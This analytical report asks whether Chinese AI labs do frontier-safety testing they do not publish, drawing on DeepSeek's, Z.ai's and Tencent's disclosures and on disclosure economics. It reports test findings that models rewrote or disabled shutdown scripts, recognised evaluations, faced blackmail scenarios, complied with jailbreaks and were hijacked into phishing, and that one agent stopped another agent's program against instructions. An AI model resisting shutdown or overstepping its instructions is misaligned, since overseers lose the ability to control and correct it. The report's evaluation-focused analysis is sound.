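The announcement doesn't fit well with the idea that fear of Washington keeps companies quiet. Moonshot said publicly that its new model was far better at hacking than the last one, only three months after the White House had threatened the company with sanctions. But the announcement also made Moonshot look responsible, and customers can take a high hacking score as a sign that a model is very good with software.

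Z.ai's launch document for GLM-5.3 likewise contains results. Alibaba and Tencent have offered less. The Shanghai news site Guancha reports that both recently announced they would reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models because of the risks of releasing weights. These promises will mean little until the companies publish scores from before and after the change.

Many of these disclosures concern hacking, probably because a company can advertise its model's coding ability and its own restraint in the same table. It gains much less from announcing that its model knows how to culture a pathogen, since few paying customers want that ability.

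### An assessment DeepSeek could not veto

In November 2026 DeepSeek went further than any of its Chinese competitors had and also published biology results, through an outside tester. It commissioned the evaluation from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, which published the findings as *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). They agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. Concordia designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek had no right to revise or veto the findings.

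Concordia compared the model with its predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Risk | What Concordia found |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack | The model helps users find and exploit software flaws, but can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biology | It beats human baselines on some tests and may help with laboratory troubleshooting and reading DNA sequences |
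| Chemistry | It knows a lot, but less than the strongest models tested |
| Manipulation | Its covert attempts are easier to spot than its predecessor's, but it avoids harmful persuasion less than other models do |
| Loss of control | It has limited ability to copy or improve itself, but without guardrails it rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases |

With guardrails, the model rewrote the shutdown scripts in 12% of cases. Jailbreaks that adapted to its defences cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails, which downloaded copies lack, restored 18.2 to 47.3 points. Concordia also warned that the model often recognised some of the tests as tests, including those on shutdown, so its behaviour in real use could differ.

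A company very afraid of bad publicity would not have agreed to these terms. In the invented example of the bioweapons test, publishing the result, whatever it was, was worth −20 units to the company. Publishing would break even if an alarming result did about 33 units of harm instead of 100, or if the chance of such a result was 10% instead of 30%. DeepSeek may have had reason to expect mild results. Concordia found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas, and a developer usually knows roughly how its model compares with others. Commissioning such a test would be riskier for a company with the most capable model in the world.

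The worst finding was also already known. A month earlier another Chinese group, Fangcun AI, had tested a different DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash. The model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), a Reuters report, called this an unusual public assessment of a Chinese model by a Chinese group. Fangcun took no money from DeepSeek and used only the public service, so DeepSeek had no obvious way to stop it. A company has little to lose from a commissioned report with a figure of 40% if outsiders can already publish one of 39%.

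### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December 2026, about a week after Concordia's assessment, DeepSeek put a 12-page summary of its risk policy on its website. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes it as China's first frontier-risk policy written specifically for open-weight releases. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

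DeepSeek will decide separately whether to offer a model online and whether to release its weights. Before releasing weights, it will test the model in all four areas without the online service's filters. Testers will ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article in the business daily Yicai, 刘 (2026) uses deception to illustrate the second question, explaining that a model that can deceive people poses a different risk from one that is also inclined to.

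DeepSeek then gives the model a level in each area by comparing it with other companies' models.

| Level | How the model compares in that risk area | Can DeepSeek release the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | Yes, after the usual safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but behind the leading closed models | Only after further risk analysis, safeguards and approval by the ethics committee |
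| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Only if the analysis shows an internally documented safety margin below DeepSeek's "red lines" |

The red lines describe unacceptable dangers. DeepSeek took them from a framework by Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

Based on Concordia's findings, V4 Pro 0813 would be L1 in every area, so DeepSeek could release it without a committee vote, and the policy would have changed little for that model. The policy is also weakened because the boundary between L1 and L2 rises whenever any company releases a more dangerous model. If the strongest open-weight model scores 81% on a hacking test, DeepSeek could treat a model that scores 80% as L1, even if the same score would have made it L3 a year earlier. Companies could therefore release increasingly dangerous models without any of them deciding that the new level was safe. DeepSeek plans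 to estimate how much risk each release adds and how much builds up over successive releases, which could catch the problem if its staff act on the estimates.

The policy only outlines the methods and contains no test results. Zhidongxi reports that DeepSeek has promised to publish more in each new model's "model card", a short document released with the model. The card will list the risks tested, summarise the results (including those from outside the company) and explain why the model was released. If DeepSeek keeps this promise, its next major release will have a fuller safety disclosure than almost any Chinese model has had so far.

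DeepSeek will document the safety margin for an L3 model internally, and ChinaTechNews notes that the company has not committed to publishing the full analysis. Outsiders would learn that a committee found the margin adequate, but they might not learn how wide it was or how DeepSeek measured it. They also couldn't check it against fixed numerical limits, because DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead.

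The most alarming results may never be published. If DeepSeek finds a risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). A model that never launches gets no model card, so under this policy the public would hear about the tests that models passed, but a test that stopped a launch could remain unpublished.

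### The document disappears

On 4 December, one day after publication, Guancha noticed that DeepSeek had taken the policy off its website. DeepSeek gave no reason.

DeepSeek may have removed the policy because an official objected, which would be the best evidence yet that publishing safety work causes trouble at home. But Guancha reported the removal that afternoon and summarised the policy at length from copies that readers had saved, which it would have been less likely to do if the authorities had wanted to suppress the subject. DeepSeek may instead have withdrawn the text to reword it, since many developers had read it as a sign that the company would stop releasing its weights, on which it had built its reputation. It is also possible that somebody uploaded the policy too early.

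Copies of DeepSeek's document survive, but whatever the reason for its removal, a company can more easily ignore a promise that is no longer on its website. Even before the removal, 刘 questioned whether a voluntary commitment would hold when safety and commercial interests conflict.

### Was anybody punished?

No regulator, in China or abroad, is reported to have punished any of these companies for a safety disclosure. The US government's main actions against Moonshot and Z.ai came before the disclosures described here. DeepSeek admitted R1's weaknesses in September 2025 and kept releasing models.

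Investors don't seem to have been deterred either. On 19 November 2026, Yicai ran a headline asking whether DeepSeek had closed a funding round of about 100 billion yuan, with 31 backers identified. Concordia's assessment came out a week later. If the money was already committed by then, DeepSeek may have waited until it was safe to publish, though it would still have known that it would need investors again.

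The evidence is biased because the companies that publish are the ones that expect to go unpunished. A company with a much worse result, or worse relations with its regulator, could have good reasons to stay quiet. But punishment could have followed publication in several cases by now, and the only possible sign of it on record is a PDF that was deleted for unknown reasons.

### Why the disclosures came in 2026

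Apart from the R1 paper, the detailed disclosures all date from 2026. One reason is that the models had become more dangerous. A developer can more easily dismiss the risk as someone else's problem when its model scores 33% on a hacking test than when it scores 90.5%.

Official attitudes had also changed. TC260's latest guidance, from September, discusses loss of control at length. That month the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in November, China's account of the talks included the aim of keeping AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke reported. A company that admits its model sometimes resists being shut down is now describing a problem its own government has named. Even Guancha's coverage changed. In June it ran an article accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of playing up a Chinese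 threat. In December it compared DeepSeek's policy with the two American companies' latest safety measures and treated all three as responses to the same problem. Two articles don't prove a change of line, but the second would have been odd to publish if caution about AI were still seen mainly as an American trick.

European law may have had a more direct effect on DeepSeek. DeepSeek's policy uses the EU's term "systemic risk", and its four risk areas closely match the four in the EU's Code of Practice, though the European list also includes radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek called its document a policy summary, which is what the code sometimes asks companies to publish. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, four months before DeepSeek's document appeared. The EU's AI Office also chose Concordia as one of 20 organisations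 for a workshop on standards for outside evaluators.

DeepSeek could have taken the same four areas from the Chinese framework where it got its red lines, so the resemblance doesn't prove a legal motive. But a legal motive would explain why the company published a policy after years without one, and why it chose an outside tester, which the code generally expects for models with systemic risk. It would also mean that DeepSeek changed its behaviour when publishing began to bring a benefit, which fits the commercial explanation for silence better than the political ones.

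## What signs are there of unpublished frontier-safety work?

DeepSeek published almost nothing on severe risks for years before its disclosures of late 2026. If DeepSeek or its competitors were testing for those risks all along, some sign of it should have appeared by now. An employee might have talked, a company might have described its practices in a survey, or a model might behave better than Chinese law requires. There are a few signs of each kind, mostly at DeepSeek and Z.ai.

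### DeepSeek's unpublished evaluation

The South China Morning Post reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek had privately evaluated its models for frontier risks. If the report is right, at least one Chinese AI company has done frontier-safety work without publishing it.

Chang and Hsiao write that the scope and timing of the evaluation are unavailable and that attempts to get a comment from DeepSeek failed. They describe the evaluation as an assessment of risks to "public safety and social stability". Chinese officials count political unrest as a threat to social stability, so on this description alone DeepSeek might have been doing content testing.

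MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also carries news, gives a more specific account of the same story. It says the tests focused on whether the models could copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, both clearly frontier-safety subjects. That is the most important detail in the story, but a crypto exchange's summary is a poor source for it. Neither account identifies the models, the method or the findings.

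MEXC attributes the claim to one unnamed "person familiar with the matter", who may have run the tests or heard about them from a colleague. Somebody close to DeepSeek would also have had a reason to exaggerate, because the story makes the company look responsible and contains nothing that anyone can check. But the claim is modest and easy to believe, because DeepSeek has the models, computers and engineers, and a set of hacking exercises is not a big project for such a company. The unnamed source makes the claim only slightly more believable.

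In 2026 DeepSeek hired Concordia AI to test for cyberattacks and self-copying, among other things. This fits the story, but it happened more than a year later, and a company that had never run such a test could also have hired Concordia. The story also concerns only one evaluation. Nothing in either account suggests that DeepSeek repeated it on the next model, or that a bad result could have stopped a launch.

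The risk policy that DeepSeek briefly published in December 2026 is slightly better evidence of a lasting programme. DeepSeek described the policy as its internal framework and published only a summary, so its staff have presumably written more than it has published. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek requires its safety evaluation teams to be independent of the teams that manage releases, and that its ethics committee has at least seven members. The requirement implies that DeepSeek has safety evaluation teams, but it may have created them recently, so the policy is weak evidence about what DeepSeek was doing in 2025.

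### What Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute

Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, so its answers are an unusual first-hand account of what a Chinese developer does in private.

| Subject | Z.ai's answer |
|---|---|
| Independent tests for dangerous capabilities before releasing its best public model | None commissioned |
| Technical safety staff | A "Safety Center" with ten or more people |
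| The centre's work | Immediate product safety, including preventing jailbreaks and building safety classifiers |
| Safety framework | None published |
| Plan for keeping human-level AI safe and controllable | Exists internally; unpublished because the field is changing fast and solutions are uncertain |
| Emergencies | Can withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours; has held a live drill; has round-the-clock government contacts for specific risks |

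Z.ai's answer about its safety staff is evidence against a large hidden frontier-safety programme. The institute asked companies to list any teams working on subjects such as dangerous-capability evaluations, and to distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research. OpenAI listed groups for dangerous-capability evaluations, interpretability and work against scheming, while Z.ai listed only product safety. A panel was about to grade Z.ai, so the company had good reason to mention any frontier-safety team it could.

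Another answer suggests that Z.ai does some frontier testing anyway. The institute asked whether companies had trained a model to excel at a dangerous task before release, which shows how harmful the model could become if someone deliberately trained it to be. The test is especially relevant to open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can train it this way. Z.ai appears to have answered that it had done this in one or two areas and ticked "Deceptive alignment / Autonomy". Deceptive alignment means that a model pretends to share its developers' aims.

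If Z.ai ran that test, it did demanding frontier-safety work that no Chinese rule requires, but its answer included no method or result. OpenAI told the institute that it had skipped this kind of test for GPT-5.5, whose weights it has not released. It said it had run the test on its open-weight gpt-oss, for biology and hacking, and had published a paper on the findings.

Z.ai also appears to have formal risk rules for models that its own staff use widely, though these are less strict than its rules for public releases. The internal rules cover scheming, cyberattacks, AI research and whether a model understands its own situation. The company appears to keep logs of internal use for at least 30 days and to monitor what the models do. In its summary, the institute likewise credits Z.ai with some "internal-deployment threat mitigation". Chinese filing rules exempt models that stay inside the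 company, so Z.ai would be doing this work without a regulator asking for it.

Another answer, if it is Z.ai's, appears to show that the company has a written policy of notifying a regulator, but not the public, when a model exceeds its threshold for unacceptable risk. Serious findings could therefore stay out of public view. Z.ai has published no framework with thresholds, so outsiders can't tell what would trigger that notice. Like any duty to report bad results, the policy might also discourage testing.

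These answers deserve some caution because Z.ai mostly ticked boxes. The details about 12-hour withdrawals and live drills come from options that the institute wrote. The institute asked companies not to share confidential information, so it could not have expected much proof. After reading the answers, its reviewers were not persuaded about Z.ai's testing and gave the company an F for risk assessment.

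Based on the survey, it is fairly likely that Z.ai does some unpublished frontier-safety work, but unlikely that it had a programme like OpenAI's in mid-2026.

### Alibaba, Tencent and visitors to the labs

Alibaba Cloud did not answer the survey, but the institute credits it with a "two-layered safety strategy" made up of the team that builds the Qwen models and Alibaba's security team. The institute also found that the company disclosed more than its peers about "misalignment propensity", a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions.

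Two layers could mean that one group checks the model while another looks for abuse of the finished service. Any internet company of Alibaba's size needs security staff to deal with fraud, stolen accounts and intruders, so the second layer is evidence of unpublished frontier-safety work only if some of those staff test models for severe risks.

Tencent provides a more specific sign. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tencent worked with two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, to test its Hy4 model before release in November 2026. Testing before launch is more useful than testing afterwards because the company can still fix the model or hold it back. So far the evidence covers only one recent model. If Tencent does the same for its next few models, it will have the kind of systematic testing that the middle version of the hypothesis describes.

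Visitors to China's AI industry, such as Asia Society's observers and China Chatbot, reported compliance and haste but little sign of frontier-safety work.

A company that keeps test results from the public is unlikely to show them to a foreign newsletter writer, so these accounts can't rule out private tests. They are better evidence about the size of the effort, because engineers like talking about their work, and a lab with fifty people studying deception would have trouble hiding it from every visitor. The visitors' impressions therefore count against the strong version of the hypothesis, that Chinese safety work rivals that of the leading American labs. They provide very little evidence about whether smaller efforts exist, such as three people at Moonshot running a set of biology questions before each launch.

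### Would hidden work show in the models?

Evaluating a model does not by itself change it. A company could learn that its model gives useful help with a cyberattack, file the result and release the model unchanged. Outsiders can only hope to see what the company did to reduce the danger.

CAISI, the US government's testing body, looked at DeepSeek's safeguards in 2025. Its parent agency, NIST, published the results on 30 September, the same month as the newspaper story about DeepSeek's private evaluation. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks covering performance, security and censorship.

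In one test, CAISI sent the models openly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. In another test, the models worked as agents on ordinary tasks while CAISI fed them malicious instructions meant to divert them. This test produced the 12-fold difference that CNAS cited. In the simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

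CAISI is hardly neutral, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used its results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But only a large bias could turn a small difference into 94% against 8%, and DeepSeek had admitted in *Nature* that R1 was relatively unsafe without external controls.

These results show that DeepSeek had not made its models hard to misuse, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it had tested them. R1-0528 dates from May 2025, and nobody outside the company knows when the private evaluation took place, so DeepSeek may have finished it too late to change that model. It may also have tested what the model could do and paid little attention to how easily users could get harmful help from it. Or it may have found the weakness and released the model anyway, in which case its unpublished safety work protected nobody.

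CAISI tested DeepSeek again in April 2026, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covers ability and cost and has no new jailbreaking or hijacking results, so it can't show whether the safeguards had improved. V4 Pro solved an estimated 32% of a set of difficult hacking exercises, compared with 46% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5. CAISI put the model's overall ability about eight months behind the leading American models.

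That gap gives DeepSeek an innocent reason to test less. If stronger hacking models are already on sale, its own model may add little danger. In its December policy, DeepSeek similarly treats a model as lower risk when a more capable open-weight model exists. This argument is weaker when the stronger models are closed, because their owners can block dangerous users, while DeepSeek can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

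Open weights also make it harder to judge DeepSeek's safety effort. CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud hardware, without the filters DeepSeek uses in its own service. Concordia found that guardrails made the model much less likely to rewrite shutdown scripts, so a tester who examines only the weights will miss some safety work.

But a developer that releases its weights knows that its filters don't go with them. The protection that matters against a determined attacker is whatever DeepSeek has trained into the model. Stan reports that the American research group FAR.AI found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle across high-risk areas. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 also did badly when CAISI tested its safeguards, although Z.ai had told the Future of Life Institute that its safety staff worked on jailbreaks and classifiers.

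### Better behaviour in 2026, with gaps

DeepSeek's newer models show signs of improved safety. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash in October 2026 to test whether it would go beyond a user's instructions, avoid human oversight or improperly influence people. According to AsiaOne, the model did better than earlier V4 systems in scenarios involving blackmail, access to potentially dangerous tools and explicit instructions to allow shutdown. Concordia found the August version of V4 Pro much safer than the April one.

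These improvements may be the best indirect evidence of private frontier testing at DeepSeek. China's filing tests don't cover whether a model would blackmail somebody, so a company that cared only about compliance would have no reason to work on that behaviour. A company that does work on it will usually measure it before and after. If DeepSeek made these improvements deliberately, it probably tested for blackmail more than once during 2026.

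There are two other explanations. A model that gets better at following instructions will also do better when a tester tells it to accept shutdown, even without any special safety work. Newer models may also be better at recognising tests. Fangcun and Concordia warned that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being evaluated, and a model that behaves well only when it notices a test will look safer than it is.

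The remaining failures fit the first of these explanations quite well. V4.1 Flash almost always accepted shutdown when the testers told it to, but often resisted when they only warned that shutdown was coming. In a separate long task, it stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, although it had instructions not to interfere with that agent. Fangcun's researchers wrote that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution".

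DeepSeek may have known about these failures before Fangcun found them. It has a commercial reason to look for them, since customers will complain if their agents shut down other people's programs. Fangcun says that in the week after its release, V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models, and handled about 33.6 trillion tokens. With that much traffic, engineers could easily study disobedient agents as a reliability problem without calling it safety. Some unpublished frontier-safety work may therefore be recorded as ordinary product testing.

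Neither outside group could determine what DeepSeek knew. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) explains that even Concordia, which had a contract with DeepSeek, used "black-box" tests. In these tests, evaluators observe what a model does without examining how it works inside. They can measure how often it resists shutdown, but they don't learn whether its developer had already measured this.

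### State-backed testing is public

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory does some of the detailed Chinese testing for severe risks, and it publishes its findings. The first version of its risk report, the series by Liu and colleagues, appeared in July 2025 and covers seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, manipulation, strategic deception and AI systems that carry out AI research without control. For each area, the researchers consider where somebody might deploy the model, who or what would cause the harm, and which abilities would make it possible.

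This work is public and the companies didn't do it, so it doesn't support the hypothesis that they do safety work they don't publish. It does weaken the excuse that a company would have to invent methods for testing its models. Researchers in China already know how to run frontier tests, and the laboratory and Concordia have published a framework that any developer can use.

The laboratory may reduce private testing, because a manager might see little point in paying for tests that a state institute will run for free. But the two DeepSeek models that the laboratory named in its warning about self-copying were already public. A test that can still stop a release has to come from the developer or from someone it gives early access, as Tencent did with Hy4.

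## How much can be inferred from silence?

Some signs suggest that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Tencent do frontier testing privately. For most other leading Chinese developers, outsiders have little evidence beyond the absence of published results. Economists first argued that when a seller could prove a product is good but doesn't, the buyer should assume the worst. Later work found conditions under which that would be a mistake.

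### Apples in a box

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a monopolist selling closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can print a minimum number on the box or print nothing, but can't lie, because anyone can count the apples afterwards. Suppose the seller prints "at least six". A seller with more would have printed a higher number and charged more, so the box must contain exactly six. If there is no label, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty, since even a seller with three apples would have gained by mentioning them. Sellers can work this out too, so they label their boxes accurately without any law requiring it.

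*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who knows several facts about a product and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is bad, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

This argument would make Chinese AI companies' silence damning only if several conditions held. The seller has to know the quality of the product, and buyers have to know that the seller knows. Buyers also have to care about quality, and disclosure has to be free and easy to check. Grossman warned that the result does not hold when disclosure is costly.

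Open-weight developers meet the checking condition fairly well, because outsiders can rerun a published test on the same model. A general claim of safety is harder to check. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which no patient can verify. The doctor could offer a refund if the illness came back, and the offer would be convincing because a bad doctor couldn't afford to make it. AI companies have no good equivalent for severe risks, since no start-up could compensate the victims of an epidemic.

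Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A technical report with thirty coding scores and no biology test might deserve the same suspicion. But most of its readers probably want a coding model and won't notice that a biology test is missing.

### Adding a cost

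In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to the theory. Smith's Stanford teaching notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, give a simple version that is easy to adapt to AI safety.

Suppose companies' safety quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each company knows its own. The audience (customers, investors and officials) rewards a company with *w* times the quality it believes the company has. Publishing proof reduces that reward by *c*. A company of quality *q* therefore gets *wq* − *c* if it publishes, and *w* times the average quality of the silent companies if it doesn't.

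Companies above some threshold *T* publish, and those below it don't. The silent ones are spread evenly between 0 and *T*, so their average quality is *T*/2. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

*wT* − *c* = *wT*/2, so *T* = 2*c*/*w*

With *w* = 1 and *c* = 0.2, the threshold is 0.4. A company of quality 0.3 would get 0.1 by publishing and 0.2 by staying silent, so it stays silent. The audience is right to think less of silent companies, but it should rate them at 0.2 on average, not zero.

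As the cost rises, silence becomes less informative. Once *c* reaches half of *w*, the threshold reaches 1 and even a perfect company gains nothing by publishing. Every company then stays silent, so the audience learns nothing about quality from silence and rates them all at 0.5, as it would have before any of them could publish.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the burden of publishing to the reward, so a small reward has the same effect as a heavy burden. All companies stay silent if the burden is 0.5 and the reward is 1, and also if the burden is 0.02 and the reward is 0.04. A company can therefore leave a safety result unpublished even when writing it up would take only an afternoon and there is no censor or blacklist, because almost nobody would reward the company for it.

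Companies probably gain little from working on severe AI risks, because the harm would fall mostly on people who aren't their customers. *Unmitigated?* (2026) found that 32% of the world's 100 largest companies, and an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000, did not publicly acknowledge any AI risks. The companies that did acknowledge risks focused on operational problems such as discrimination and hardly mentioned the risks experts considered most severe. Since large companies worldwide rarely mention severe risks, even though doing so takes one sentence and no testing, silence about them doesn't need a specifically Chinese explanation.

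Companies can also benefit from each other's silence. In the example with a cost of 0.2, a company of quality 0.1 gets 0.2 when the better companies publish, but would get 0.5 if nobody did. Smith points out that firms would prefer to commit to never publishing, because publishing costs them money and doesn't raise the average opinion of them. In this example, companies get 0.38 on average when they choose freely and 0.5 when all of them are silent. Such a pact would be hard to keep, since any company above 0.7 would gain by breaking it. It would hold much better in an industry where the reward for publishing was small.

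### Adding doubt about whether there is a result

In the examples so far, every company has a result. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, even when releasing it would not affect the firm's future earnings. One explanation is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager is withholding bad news or has no information. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed this idea and found that managers would disclose only some of what they know.

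The same scale from 0 to 1 shows how far this can go. Suppose publishing is free, a share *n* of companies have never tested their models, and the untested companies are of average quality (0.5). A tested company publishes if its quality is above what the audience expects of a silent company. The threshold is therefore equal to the average quality of the whole silent group:

*T* = [0.5*n* + (1 − *n*) × *T* × *T*/2] ÷ [*n* + (1 − *n*) × *T*]

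The threshold is *T* = √*n* ÷ (1 + √*n*), where *n* is the share of companies that have never tested. If a quarter have never tested, the threshold is one third. Even if nearly all have never tested, it stays below one half, because a company with an above-average result always gains by publishing it.

Doubt alone therefore keeps only below-average results hidden, and in this example hidden results can never outnumber published ones. The invisible-work hypothesis requires much more hidden work than visible work, so it can hold only if publishing is also burdensome or poorly rewarded.

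In SemiAnalysis's count, 3.6% of Chinese releases had a published safety result. The share could be that low because companies do little safety work, or because they do much more than they publish.

| | Publishing is costly and every company has tested | Publishing is free and many companies have not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Tested and published | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Tested and stayed silent | 96.4% | 3.5% |
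| Never tested | 0% | 92.9% |

An outsider who knows only how many companies publish can't tell which column is closer to the truth. The first would strongly support the invisible-work hypothesis, and the second would nearly refute it.

Real companies sometimes disclose their worse results, which never happens in either example. DeepSeek admitted weaknesses in R1 after *Nature*'s referees asked about safety, and later let Concordia publish unflattering findings. Smith describes a similar puzzle in finance, where managers often disclose bad news. They may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or may worry that investors will sue them for keeping quiet.

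### From silence to a probability

The hypothesis is about whether companies do the work, so the next step is to turn silence into a probability that they do.

Take 200 labs, of which 100 do frontier-safety work and 100 don't. Before anyone looks at what a lab has published, the chance that it does the work is 50%. The 100 labs that don't do it have nothing to publish, so all of them are silent. Suppose conditions are so discouraging that a lab that does the work stays silent 95% of the time. There are then 195 silent labs, and 95 of them do the work:

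95 ÷ (95 + 100) = 49%

Silence has barely changed the estimate. If labs that do the work stay silent only 30% of the time, the result is quite different:

30 ÷ (30 + 100) = 23%

In general, the odds that a silent lab does safety work are the starting odds multiplied by the chance that a lab doing such work would stay silent. That chance can't be more than 100%, so silence can never raise the odds, and good reasons for silence can at most keep it from lowering them. Somebody who began at 20% would end at 19% in the discouraging conditions, however persuasive the reasons were.

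Having a good reason to hide safety work does not mean a company is probably hiding any. The estimated probability that such work exists can be raised only by evidence that is more likely to appear if it exists than if it doesn't, such as a leak about a private evaluation or a survey answer that describes one. The initial estimate also has to be based on something other than the motive for secrecy, such as what the company would gain by testing and whether it employs people who could do it.

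Some companies are more likely than others to leave safety work unpublished, and that likelihood changes over time. In 2024 a Chinese lab with a good biology result might well have kept it unpublished. DeepSeek promised in December 2026 to publish risk results with each new model, but soon removed the policy from its website. If it releases its next major model without them, readers will be able to infer more from that silence than from its earlier silence.

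### Why 813 silent releases are not 813 pieces of evidence

SemiAnalysis found nothing on safety for 813 of the 857 releases. Multiplying the 95% chance of silence by itself 813 times would give a probability of less than one in a billion billion, which would seem to prove that Chinese companies do no safety work.

The calculation is wrong because it treats every release as a separate decision. A company that decides once not to publish safety results and then releases ninety models has made one decision. Many of the releases are also variants of a single model.

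Silence from several companies is stronger evidence than silence from one if they decide independently whether to publish. Suppose that either all nine companies do safety work or none does, that the two possibilities start out equally likely, and that all nine companies are silent. If each company doing the work has a 95% chance of staying silent, the chance that all nine would is 0.95^9, or 63%. The probability that they do the work falls from 50% to 39%, compared with 49% after silence from a single company.

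Even nine is probably too many independent observations to count. The companies answer to the same regulators, sell to similar customers and read each other's technical reports, so a habit of leaving out safety results could spread from one to the rest. If they were all following the same habit, their silence would be closer to a single observation.

The importance of whether the companies decide separately depends on how likely a company doing safety work is to stay silent. If that chance is 30%, treating their silence as one observation leaves the hypothesis with a probability of 23%, while treating it as nine independent observations would lower that to about 0.002%. A critic who thinks publishing is easy therefore has to show that the companies decide separately before treating their shared silence as overwhelming evidence.

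### When the reason for silence also stops the work

The calculations above changed the chance of silence but kept the starting probability fixed. In practice, the two can change together, because a reason not to publish can also be a reason not to do the work.

Proof that labs have a reason not to publish safety work can make it less likely that a silent lab does such work, if the reason also discourages the work itself. Suppose that without the reason, half of labs would do safety work and 30% of those would stay silent about it. A silent lab would then have a 23% chance of doing the work. Suppose the reason raises the rate of silence to 95% but cuts the share of labs that do the work from 50% to 20%. The chance then falls to 19%. With these rates of silence, the reason raises the chance only if more than 24% of labs still do the work.

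*How to Sell Hard Information* (2020) summarises two economic models in which sellers decide whether to test their products. In Matthews and Postlewaite's (1985) model, sellers test and disclose everything if disclosure is voluntary, but don't test if they must disclose whatever they find. Silence under a duty to disclose therefore means that the seller hasn't tested, so buyers have no reason to suspect a bad result. In Shavell's (1994) model, sellers each have a testing cost that only they know. Buyers then have less reason to assume the worst of a silent seller, who may have found the test too expensive.

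*Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) gives some support to the other side. A seller might like to promise not to gather any information, but can't keep that promise if gathering it is secret and easy enough, because the chance of finding something good to show buyers is too tempting. A Chinese lab might well give in to that temptation with a set of hacking exercises, which an engineer can run overnight without telling anybody. The argument is weaker for a trial of whether a model helps biology students in a laboratory, which takes weeks and involves many people. The temptation also depends on having an audience that would reward a good result, and Chinese companies mostly lack one.

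A company will therefore do unpublished safety work only if it decides that a test is worth running for what the company itself will learn, and that the results are not worth publishing. Each of the four proposed reasons affects these two decisions differently.

Confidential filing doesn't discourage content testing, which the law requires, and it has little effect on frontier testing. Only the separate duty to report software flaws gives companies a reason not to look for them.

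Censorship is the clearest reason a company might do safety work but not publish it. A Chinese company has to train its models to respect political limits whether or not it publishes anything, so only reporting the work would cause embarrassment. This makes unpublished content-safety work very plausible, but it is little evidence of unpublished hacking and biology tests. A manager might also avoid research on deception, because it could reveal models that conceal political facts.

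In the invented example of the bioweapons test, fear of officials and investors can lead the company to hide the result if a leak is unlikely, or to skip the test if a leak is likely or the company must report what it finds.

Competition discourages testing even more than publishing, because a thorough evaluation of dangerous capabilities costs far more than adding the score to a technical report. A company is therefore likely to run tests it doesn't publish only if it wants the results for its own use.

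### What each reason predicts

A company with unpublished safety results and a company with none look the same as long as both stay silent. But they should respond differently to events such as a new rule or an outside test, and there should be detectable differences in their staffing and models.

| Reason for silence | What to expect if the work is hidden | What to expect if the work is absent |
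|---|---|---|
| Confidential filing | Officials hold frontier results for named models. If a new rule required publication, companies could quickly produce results from before the rule. | Files contain only content tests. A new rule would lead to hiring, delays and results that all date from after it. |
| Censorship | Companies publish hacking and biology scores but leave out prompts, training data and political refusals. Their safeguards against ordinary dangers hold up in outside tests. | Hacking and biology scores are missing too. Models handle political questions carefully but give way easily on dangerous ones. |
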